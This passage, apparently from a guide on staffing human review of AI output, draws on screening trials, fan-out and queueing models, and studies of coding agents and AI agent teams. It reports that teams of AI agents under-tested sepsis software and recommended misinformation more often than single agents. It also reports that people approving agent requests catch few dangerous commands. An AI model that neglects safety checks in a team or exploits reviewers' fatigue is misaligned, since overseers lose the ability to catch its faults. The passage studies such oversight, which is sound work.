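Cymek and colleagues suggest that students who followed the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. But the low-prevalence effect would produce the same result, because these students had gone through 240 boards with no unmarked defects. The difference is also statistically significant only in a one-sided test, so this experiment should carry less weight than those involving only people.

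Talking while checking doesn't seem to help either. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to look for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

### Two readers in breast screening

The best evidence from real work comes from English breast screening, where two trained readers judge every woman's X-rays and either can ask to *recall* her for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a small group decides. At some centres the second reader works *blind*, without seeing the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and non-blind second reading across 1,119,191 women at 43 centres.

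Where the second reader worked blind, screening found 3,355 cancers. The first reader had picked out 3,066 of these, so the second reader and arbitration added 289, or about 9%. At the same time, 28% fewer women without cancer were recalled than if the first reader's decisions had stood. A single reader couldn't achieve both by becoming stricter or more lenient. The comparison slightly favours double reading, because a first reader who knows that somebody else will look may recall women more freely than one working alone. Some centres also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall.

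The same data show how far two experts' misses can overlap. Cooper and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared in the three years after screening. Of this larger total, the first reader picked out 74% and the second 78%. If their misses had been independent, at least one of them would have picked out 94%, but screening found 81%. Some of the missing cancers had probably not started to grow, or were too small for anyone to see, and arbitration may have dismissed others. Even so, the second reading added much less than it would have if the misses had been independent.

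Seeing the first reader's decision mattered mainly when that decision was to recall. Second readers disagreed with 33% of recalls when they could see the first reader's decision, and with 39% when working blind. Knowing that the first reader had seen nothing suspicious made almost no difference. Copying a mistaken recall is harmful because cases on which both readers agree usually skip arbitration, so nobody catches the false alarm.

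Centres with blind reading recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% compared with 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. Blinding can't explain all of the difference in recall, because first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and first readers had no earlier decision to copy. Those centres may have had more experienced staff or different patients.

Cooper and colleagues discuss a Dutch programme in which blinding had a different effect. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blind reading found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% when the second reader could see the first decision, but it also produced more false alarms. The benefit of independent opinions therefore depends on how an organisation handles disagreements.

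The insurance office can work this out for its own drafts. The table assumes two independent reviewers, each with the office's catch rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 4%, and an arbiter who reads the file and decides correctly 90% of the time.

| Rule | Faulty drafts stopped, of 50 | Sound drafts stopped, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 38 |
| Stop the draft if either reviewer flags it | 42 | 74 |
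| Stop the draft only if both flag it | 18 | 2 |
| An arbiter decides when they disagree | 40 | 9 |

The arbiter would see 97 drafts a day, which would take about 24 hours at 15 minutes each. Requiring both reviewers to flag a draft is much worse than having one reviewer. An office can adopt this rule by accident if a junior reviewer's flag counts only after a senior colleague confirms it.

### MASAI

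Reading every X-ray twice takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are scarce. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system could be used to decide which women need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

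In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% of examinations needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

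Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis that *Augmentation or erosion?* reports.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
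| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. This is about what one would expect, since 90% of examinations had one reader and 10% had two, an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

*Interval cancers* are cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main measure because they include the cancers that readers missed. The aim was to show that AI support would not raise their number by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI arrangement narrowly met that limit.

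AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may be *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

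The trial also doesn't show that the second reader was useless for 90% of women. Radiologists in the AI group had fewer second readers, but they also had the software's marks and scores, so the trial can't show how well a single reader would have done without the marks. It does support giving second readings to the cases where they are most likely to matter and leaving the rest to one well-equipped person.

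The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD used AI as a separate reader. One radiologist plus AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In another arrangement, AI joined two radiologists as a third reader. The radiologists could not see its results, and an examination with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if neither of them had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than two.

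### Why screening pairs do better than crews

No experiment has compared how flight crews and screening programmes work, so any explanation of their different results is partly inference. The best-supported explanation is that people keep up their effort when their own performance will become visible. In the 2018 experiment, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore the pair's advantage. English screening records each reader's decision separately, so a miss can be traced to a particular reader if the cancer appears later. A student crew produced only a single button press, so nobody could tell from it what the co-pilot had noticed.

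Having the two people read separately probably matters too. Second checkers kept looking when they could not see a partner's results, and McMullan's pairs did better when they worked apart. The case for a defined arbiter is less direct, resting on the arithmetic and on the drop in false alarms in England, where we can't separate the arbiter's effect from the second reader's.

Other explanations are less flattering. Breast readers are specialists who examine at least 5,000 women's X-rays a year and do one task at a time, whereas the students did several at once. In the control-room experiments, one diligent person could have made every check, so a partner had little to add. But in Cymek's search for letters, one person found fewer than half of the targets, which left many for a second person to find. Breast readers may well ease off a little when they know that a colleague will look at the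 same X-rays. Nobody has measured their effort with and without a second reader, and a second reading can be worthwhile even if both readers ease off.

### When a second reviewer pays

A second review prevents harm only through the faults that it adds to the first reviewer's catch, so the office's earlier rule becomes

add a second review if: cost of the review < fault rate × increase in catch rate × harm from one fault

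Adding a second reviewer raises the catch rate from 60% to 84% if the two reviewers miss faults independently. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the rate rises to 72%. Each review costs $4.

| Claims | Fault rate | Harm from one fault | Harm prevented if independent | Harm prevented if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreens | 1% | $200 | $0.48 | $0.24 |
| Water damage | 8% | $400 | $7.68 | $3.84 |
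| Injuries | 20% | $3,000 | $144 | $72 |

Under all of these assumptions, a second reviewer is worthwhile for injury claims but not for windscreen claims. For water damage, it depends on how independent the two reviewers are. The office could follow MASAI and use an AI filter to choose which water damage drafts get a second review. If the filter flags 70% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones, as in the earlier example, it would pick out about 44 of the 300 drafts, and 38% of those would be faulty. A second review of these prevents about $18 of harm even if the two reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

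The office should also ask whether giving the first reviewer more time would work as well as adding a second. Cymek's teams found more targets than individuals, but they spent about twice as long on each image, and none of these experiments gave one person twice the time. The office could easily test this by sending half of the injury drafts to two reviewers for six minutes each and half to one reviewer for twelve, with faults planted in both halves.

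If the office uses two people, the second should receive the draft and the claim file, but not the first reviewer's decision, marks or notes. Neither should discuss the draft until both have recorded a decision. For claims that justify a second review, it is better to send the second reviewer every draft, including those the first reviewer did not pass. Sending only the passed drafts reveals the first decision and lowers the fault rate in what the second reviewer sees from 5% to 2.1%, which may make them search less.

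The office should score each reviewer separately on planted faults and tell them their results. It should also name the arbiter in advance and give that person the file without saying which reviewer flagged the draft, so that the arbiter doesn't decide by seniority. The two reviewers should miss fewer of the same faults if they have different knowledge, or if one starts from the policy and the other from the damage report, although none of these experiments tested that.

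An office can test whether adding a second reviewer has worked by planting faults in drafts. Suppose two reviewers read drafts containing the same 100 planted faults and each misses 40. If their misses are independent, they should have about 16 in common. If they have 28 in common, the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and the office should replace one reviewer or change what that person looks at. To find out whether people check less carefully when someone else is also reviewing, the office can compare each person's score on drafts they know they are reviewing alone with their score on shared drafts.

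The office can also use two independent reviewers to estimate roughly how many natural faults both missed. If each finds 30 real faults in a day and 18 of these are the same, the first reviewer has found 60% of the second's faults. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all the faults, there were 50 in total and both reviewers missed eight. This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If there were 50 faults and the correlation was 0.5, the reviewers would have 24 in common and the same calculation would give a total of 37 or 38, so the office should treat the estimate as a minimum.

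## Setting how many AI systems one person supervises

Second reviewers and longer checks both take hours that the office may not have, so the office has to decide how much AI output each person can properly check. This is hardest with AI agents, because one person can start several and leave them running. Suppose the insurance office has agents that handle whole claims, including asking for missing documents, comparing repair quotes and preparing a payment. A claims handler starts several agents and checks each one when it stops.

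### Fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before offices had agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can run unattended before its performance drops too far. The operator then has to spend some *interaction time* on it. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep going, follows from the two:

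fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent runs for 25 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the handler can deal with five others while it runs, which gives a fan-out of six. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the fan-out falls to 2.7, so the handler can't quite manage three.

The number of agents one person can supervise therefore depends on what the office accepts as a check. A handler who spends one minute on each agent's closing summary could keep 26 agents busy but might miss faults. Reading each agent's log may not catch them all either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who checked an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large consequences. The interaction time in the formula should be the length of a check whose catch rate the office has measured.

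Even with accurate times, the formula tends to give too high a number. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimated how many robots one person could handle. It argues that neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. A handler who leaves an agent for 25 minutes when it goes wrong after ten will come back too late, while one who checks every ten minutes when it could run for 25 will keep interrupting good work. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured the number directly with people and simulated robots. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), but Olsen and Wood expected that limit to depend heavily on the task.

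### Adding waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that a machine often has to wait for its operator. The operator may be busy with another machine, or may not have noticed that this one needs help. They added the waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the office's agents waits five minutes before the handler starts a five-minute check, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5.

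Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions in one quieter and one busier half-hour session. Each person used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version. The simplest showed a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In the busier session, counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) by 36% to 67%. The drop was smallest for the most automated version, in which people mainly had to deal with exceptions.

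Most of the waiting time, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, came from people not noticing that a drone needed attention. People whose software recommended schedule changes did especially badly because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that waiting matters than that the corrected formula is accurate. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment didn't test whether people could manage the number the formula predicted. Cummings and Mitchell present that number as an upper limit, and they cite several studies in which performance suffered once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

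Some waiting is unavoidable even for a handler who notices everything, because agents finish at irregular intervals. The table uses a standard queueing model in which each agent runs for 25 minutes on average, and both runs and checks vary randomly in length.

| Agents | Average check | Share of time the handler is busy | Average wait for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 minutes | 47% | 2 minutes |
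| 4 | 5 minutes | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 72% | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 5 minutes | 81% | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 66% | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 84% | 14 minutes |
| 6 | 15 minutes | 99% | 50 minutes |

If the 70% limit holds for office work, which nobody seems to have tested, the handler should run four or five agents if the checks are short and two if they are long.

### Reviewing as a queue

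The office's ordinary drafts also wait for a reviewer. Checking 1,000 drafts a day at six minutes each takes 100 hours. If a reviewer can spend 6.5 hours a day checking, this work would fully occupy just over 15 people. To keep reviewers at 80% load, the office needs about 20.

The spare 20% looks wasteful, but waits grow very quickly as it disappears. For one reviewer, if drafts arrive at random and checks vary randomly in length,

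average wait = average check time × load ÷ (1 − load)

| Load | Average wait, in check times | Wait with six-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 54 minutes |

A reviewer who is 95% busy does only about a fifth more work than one who is 80% busy, but the drafts wait nearly five times as long.

These figures apply to a reviewer with a private queue, and an office can do much better with a shared one. On the same assumptions, drafts would wait an average of about two and a half hours if 16 reviewers had separate queues. If all 16 took the next draft from one queue, the average wait would be about eight minutes, and with 20 reviewers it would be 15 seconds. A large team sharing a queue can therefore safely be more than 80% busy. It still needs slack for busy days and absences, since losing one of 16 people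 cuts the team's available time from 104 hours to 97.5. Agents are harder to pool than drafts, because a colleague who takes over has to work out what each one was doing.

### From backlog to shallow checks

Naito writes the condition for real review as an inequality:

number of outputs × time per check ≤ reviewers' available time

When the left side is larger, either some outputs go unchecked or each gets less time. Suppose the office has 16 reviewers and receives 1,100 drafts a day instead of 1,000. It is then six hours of reviewing time short each day, which adds 60 drafts to the backlog, or 1,200 after 20 working days. The reviewers can prevent the backlog by spending 20 seconds less on each draft. At 1,500 drafts a day, they have to spend nearly two minutes less. The standard of checking can therefore fall without anyone deciding to lower it, while the team appears to the manager to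 be coping well.

The office's records may look better as a result. Naito observes that an institution learns only about the errors it detects, so it can fail to notice when undetected errors increase. If 5% of 1,500 drafts a day are faulty, there are 75 faulty drafts. If hurried reviewers catch 35% of them instead of 60%, they catch 26 a day, compared with 30 before. The log then shows fewer faults, although the number of faulty drafts that go out each day has risen from 20 to 49.

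The office should keep the time for each check fixed and let the queue grow when there is too much work. The manager can see a growing queue and respond by adding staff, starting fewer agents or openly leaving some low-stakes claims unreviewed.

### When volume outruns accuracy

A more accurate AI system can still let more faults through if people use it to produce more. If output triples while the fault rate halves, the total number of faults rises by 50%.

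| | Drafts a day | Faulty drafts | Caught | Go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Triple output, all reviewed | 3,000 | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Triple output, same reviewing hours | 3,000 | 75 | 15 | 60 |

In the middle row, 50% more faults reach claimants, even though the office has hired enough reviewers to check every draft (nearly 60 at 80% load). In the last row, the office has hired no extra reviewers, and the existing ones check a random third of the drafts as carefully as before.

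In the middle row, the faulty share of what goes out has fallen from 2% to 1%. This is a good reason to think claimants are still better off if people would otherwise have written the extra 2,000 decisions by hand, with errors of their own, but a poor one if the extra output exists only because AI made it easy to produce. Naito's argument is about fields where single failures are severe and anyone can submit more work, such as patent examination. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

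An insurer's workload depends mainly on how much damage its customers suffer, so the argument applies less directly to insurers. It would apply more if claimants began using AI to write many more claims and appeals. Hiring more reviewers would then help only temporarily. If the reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overflow by 2.6 years. Naito derives this from assumed growth rates, not from measurements of a real office.

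### Developers with several agents

Software developers already supervise several AI agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel coding agents at Microsoft. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. Their maximums were generally between three and eight, although one had sent small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

All 14 developers described extra work in coordinating and watching the agents. The developers forgot what they had asked for in one window while attending to another, and they found agents stuck on unanswered questions. One said that after a while your brain would be "fried quickly". The same developer found that letting agents work on overlapping parts of a project took more time afterwards than doing the jobs one by one.

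Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen other developers each worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without. For each project, they had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (small programming jobs).

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
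| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and the most agents people ran at once rose by about one. People did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

The 63% gain in throughput is weak evidence of how many agents a reviewer can check, because Long and colleagues left reviewing and merging code out of the tasks. A ticket took about 2.2 minutes with the tool and 3.7 without it. If each ticket also needed five minutes of review, the gain would shrink to about 20%, and with 15 minutes it would shrink to about 8%. Better dashboards reduce the time agents spend waiting, which was the main problem in the drone experiment, but they can't help much in an office where people spend most of their time on the checks themselves.

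### How much review a reliability target needs

Organisations can also limit how long an agent runs before somebody looks at it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. The builders said they kept runs short deliberately, to keep the agents reliable. Human checking was also the most common way to evaluate the agents, used by 74% of the 31 who answered that question. Newer agents can work alone for much longer, so the limits have probably loosened since the survey. The survey also did not measure whether the people who intervened caught the faults.

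In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked how much human review an agent needs to reach a given reliability. They used 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Sixteen AI systems answered each question and stated their confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold were treated as going to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

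GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet's. At the insurance office's volume and six minutes a check, that difference would be nearly ten hours of work a day. Sonnet's answers required less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

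Chatrath and colleagues warn that comparing systems at a single target can be misleading. Some systems state only a few levels of confidence, so moving the threshold by one level can send many more answers to reviewers. One system had to send 61.9% of its answers for review and another 33.9%, although they were equally accurate and the first had the more informative confidence scores.

Higher targets soon removed most of the savings. At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of every system's answers. No human reviewed anything in the study, so this result depends on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right. That assumption also means that no arrangement could exceed 90%. The plan for Claude Opus 5, which sent 22.4% of cases to people, would meet the 76% target only if reviewers resolved at least 69% of those cases correctly. An office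 should put its own reviewers' measured performance into this calculation before relying on the resulting staffing figure.

### Approving what agents ask to do

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Each request takes only a moment, so a fan-out calculation would suggest that one person can supervise many agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. An approval rate alone can't show whether people are careless, for the same reason that an override rate can't, and Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

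In a test reported by the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls *approval fatigue*.

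Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and these figures don't include how many safe commands the classifier blocked. Long sessions may also differ from short ones in ways other than the number of requests. Still, with a catch rate of 5%, manual approval was giving almost no protection by then.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Plans may also contain more to disagree with. Either way, the insurance office would do better to ask a handler for one considered decision about a payment than for 20 quick ones about opening files and sending routine emails. Similarly, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions without individual approvals and looks in when necessary, but reviews each item that affects other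 teams.

### Whether people need to see only the exceptions

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. Agents produce too much text, too quickly, for anyone to follow. Supervisors have to pursue their own goals, judge each request and foresee what might go wrong, all at once. They start approving requests out of habit, and because they do less of the underlying work, they gradually lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train new models on these approvals, the poor judgements may also shape those models.

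This position paper draws on other people's studies, and its evidence is uneven. The approval data and older work on automation support the claim about attention, but the claim about lasting loss of skill rests on newer evidence, some of which Mitchell and colleagues call initial. They would keep human oversight, but they want agents that pause at important points and help people work out where things stand, and employers who rotate supervisors and keep their skills in use.

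*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) takes a different approach. It argues that human attention should go where it is most useful, since nobody can follow hundreds of agents in detail. Agents would make most decisions alone and follow a rule for when the risk justifies pausing for a person. If only one run in ten needs a 15-minute check, the average checking time per run falls to 1.5 minutes, and the fan-out for a 25-minute agent rises from 2.7 to almost 18.

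The figure of 18 is based on the assumption that the agents reliably identify the runs that need checking, and that the handler notices and responds. The evidence for both is weak. Silent faults raise no alarm, and the systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested were often confident when they were wrong. The drone operators who handled mainly exceptions still overlooked drones that needed their attention. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code from an agent even when a monitor had explicitly warned them.

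Several exceptions can also arrive at once. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) notes that a large team of robots that ask for help can easily overwhelm its operator, and proposes that each robot weigh the length of the queue against the consequences of failing without help. That may suit a robot stuck behind a rock, but an agent about to make a large payment should wait for the operator however long the queue is.

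Foster is right that complete supervision is impossible at this scale, but the number of agents per person should depend on how many faults the alarms miss. The office can estimate that number by checking a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm, and it should include the time this takes in the fan-out calculation. Checking one in ten of these runs for 15 minutes each raises the average time per run to almost three minutes and lowers the fan-out to about ten, before counting any waiting time.

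### Finding the office's own number

Consultancies and software sellers may recommend a fixed number of agents per employee. That number is untested unless it comes with a study of how many faults people caught while supervising that many agents. Even then it would apply only to similar work, because lengthening each check from five minutes to 15 more than halves the number of agents one person can supervise.

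The office can use the formulas to choose a starting point and then run its own trial. With 15-minute checks, it might begin with two agents per handler. On randomly chosen days, handlers would run three or four instead. The office would plant faults among the results on those days and stop any planted payment from going out. It would record the catch rate, the length of each check and how long finished agents waited. If handlers catch as many faults with three agents as with two, three is safe to adopt. If the checks get shorter and the catch rate falls, handlers are keeping up with the extra agent only by checking less thoroughly.

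One handler will not meet enough planted faults to give a clear answer, so the office should pool results from people doing similar work. It should also ask them how tired they are and compare catch rates early and late in the day, because the number of systems a person can supervise in a morning's trial may be too high for a whole week. The office should repeat the trial when the AI system changes. A new version that runs for 50 minutes instead of 25 raises the calculated fan-out from 2.7 to 4.3, but if the longer run also leaves twice as much to check, the handler can still supervise only two systems.

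## Dividing roles and authority in a mixed team

Once the office knows how many drafts or agents each person can check, it has to decide who may act on the faults they find. Suppose an update makes the AI system use last year's deductible in all 300 of a day's water damage drafts. Reviewers who catch 60% of these faults correct 180 letters and let 120 wrong ones go out. They would probably catch more once they noticed the pattern, but they would then spend the rest of the day correcting the same mistake. If somebody with the authority to halt the water damage drafts does so after the first hour of an eight-hour day, about 15 wrong letters go out.

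### Five ways to organise the checking

The table compares five arrangements on an ordinary day with 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty. The reviewers, filter and arbiter are the same as in the earlier examples, and the auditor checks 30 drafts for ten minutes each.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who can stop what | What tends to get through | Faulty drafts that go out | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
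| Reviewer at the end of the line | One person sees each finished draft | The reviewer can stop that draft | Silent faults, and patterns across many drafts | 20 | 100 hours |
| Tiers | Software sees everything and people see the exceptions | The reviewer can stop the drafts that software sends up | Faults that set off no warning | 29 | 13 hours |
| Two independent reviewers and an arbiter | Two people see each draft and the arbiter sees disagreements | Both reviewers together, or the arbiter, can stop a draft | Faults that both reviewers miss | 10 | 224 hours |
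| Roving auditor | One person sees a random sample from every queue | The auditor reports, and may also have the power to halt | Nearly every individual fault | 48 or 49 | 5 hours |
| Incident lead | One person sees flags, complaints and audit results | The lead can halt the whole system | Anything that nobody reports | 50 | Minutes |

The figure of 10 assumes that the two reviewers miss faults independently. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to about 15.

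Having reviewers check finished drafts is the easiest arrangement to explain, but each reviewer sees only a small part of the output. If a new fault affects one in 20 water damage drafts, 15 drafts a day will have it. Sixteen reviewers would together catch about nine of these, and most of the reviewers who caught one would think it was an isolated mistake.

Tiers save the most reviewing time, but whoever sets the filter's threshold decides what the reviewers see. A manager with a long queue will be tempted to raise the threshold, so somebody else should control it.

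The table understates the value of the auditor and the incident lead because they prevent almost nothing on an ordinary day. The auditor is the only person who regularly looks at drafts that everyone else has passed, and the incident lead is the only one who can deal with a fault in the system rather than in a letter. A needless one-hour halt delays about 38 water damage letters by an hour, whereas each hour without a halt in the deductible example lets out 15 wrong letters, which do about $6,000 of harm. The lead should therefore halt on fairly weak evidence and ask for stronger evidence before restarting.

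### Who looks after the whole

When a team divides up its work, each part can have a capable owner while no one is responsible for the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in teams made up entirely of AI agents. They were following up *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that agents that behave well alone can behave worse as a group.

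In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 95% of cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals, so they had to choose which to favour. In another task, they wrote software to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

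Sometimes a single agent did the whole job. In the basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who each wrote one part and could not message each other. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The table shows how much better each arrangement did than the basic team, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
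|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +13 points (not significant) | +4 points |
| Named safety lead | +26 points | +2 points (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | +15 points | +5 points |
| Lead and specification together | +32 points | +9 points |
| Single agent | +24 points | +12 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the finished system, and was allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Only using both roles together helped fairly reliably across models and tasks.

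The group chat helped one model a lot on the sepsis task and another not at all. Mutual critique was also unreliable, whether a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager had to approve each piece of work, and even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help. Neither did requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager. That rule has the same weakness as the tiers in an office, because a coder who never runs the finished program has nothing to report.

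Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people or agents who would act on a problem if they were alone leave it to others. Teams ran the finished sepsis software on real data less often than single agents did, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's 24-point advantage shrank to about four points. They didn't assign the behaviours at random, though, and a Claude model classified them from the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

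Another reason for caution about the safety lead is that the safety score on the sepsis task is a catch rate with no penalty for false alarms. The lead may mostly have lowered the software's threshold for raising an alarm. An office that names a safety lead should count false alarms as well as catches.

The researchers also learned little from testing one agent about how a team of them would behave. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the basic team did 59 points worse than a single agent at catching sepsis cases, but only three points worse at recommending news. In a third task, writing proposals for consulting clients, teams of an older model scored lower on ethics than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

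### One agent each, or one for everybody

The insurance office's claims handlers each run their own agents, which may compete for the same repair firms or for the arbiter's time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with one shared agent, using simulated users in four settings. The percentages are for Claude Opus 5 and show how close each arrangement came to the best possible result or, in the clinic, how often it succeeded.

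| Setting | One shared agent | One agent per user | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead who ranked jobs by value |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | 92% | 81% | Knowing the order of priority |
| Patients booking at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | Firmer instructions about urgent bookings |

The fourth setting was a group meal order or trip booking, in which one user made a special request. The shared agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

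More communication alone would not have solved the agents' problems. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they could share patient notes but not message each other. In the group orders, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it in time in only 47–67% of cases. Letting only a lead place the order worked no better than rerunning the same team. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed met the request.

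A lead therefore helps when nobody is setting priorities, but can't make up for a message that arrives too late. In the computing-budget setting, an example of the first problem, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to 16 agents.

The shared agent also had access to every user's request from the start, so some of its advantage came from information rather than authority. Sharing an agent isn't always an option, because some parties, such as an insurer and a claimant, have opposing interests and should not rely on the same one. Within the office, a common rule for which claims are urgent would give handlers some of the benefit while letting them keep their own agents.

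### Applying this to teams with people

Neither experiment included human team members. People get tired, worry about blame and may hesitate to contradict a manager, whereas agents may keep to their assigned roles because they were trained to follow instructions closely. Agents built on the same model may also share more blind spots than human colleagues do.

The results apply most directly where AI agents in the office work with each other, such as when one prepares a payment after another has assessed the damage. For work done by people, the results are only a guide to what to test, although they fit the finding that people in pairs check less when only the team's result counts. A human safety lead would also have less information than the AI one. A coder agent can run a finished program on hundreds of patients, but a person can't read 1,000 claim files a day and would have to rely on samples.

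The office could test for gaps between roles by planting faults that are visible only when someone compares two people's work. For example, a letter might correctly promise $4,000 while the payment agent prepares a $400 payment that looks normal on its own.

### Speaking up and calling a halt

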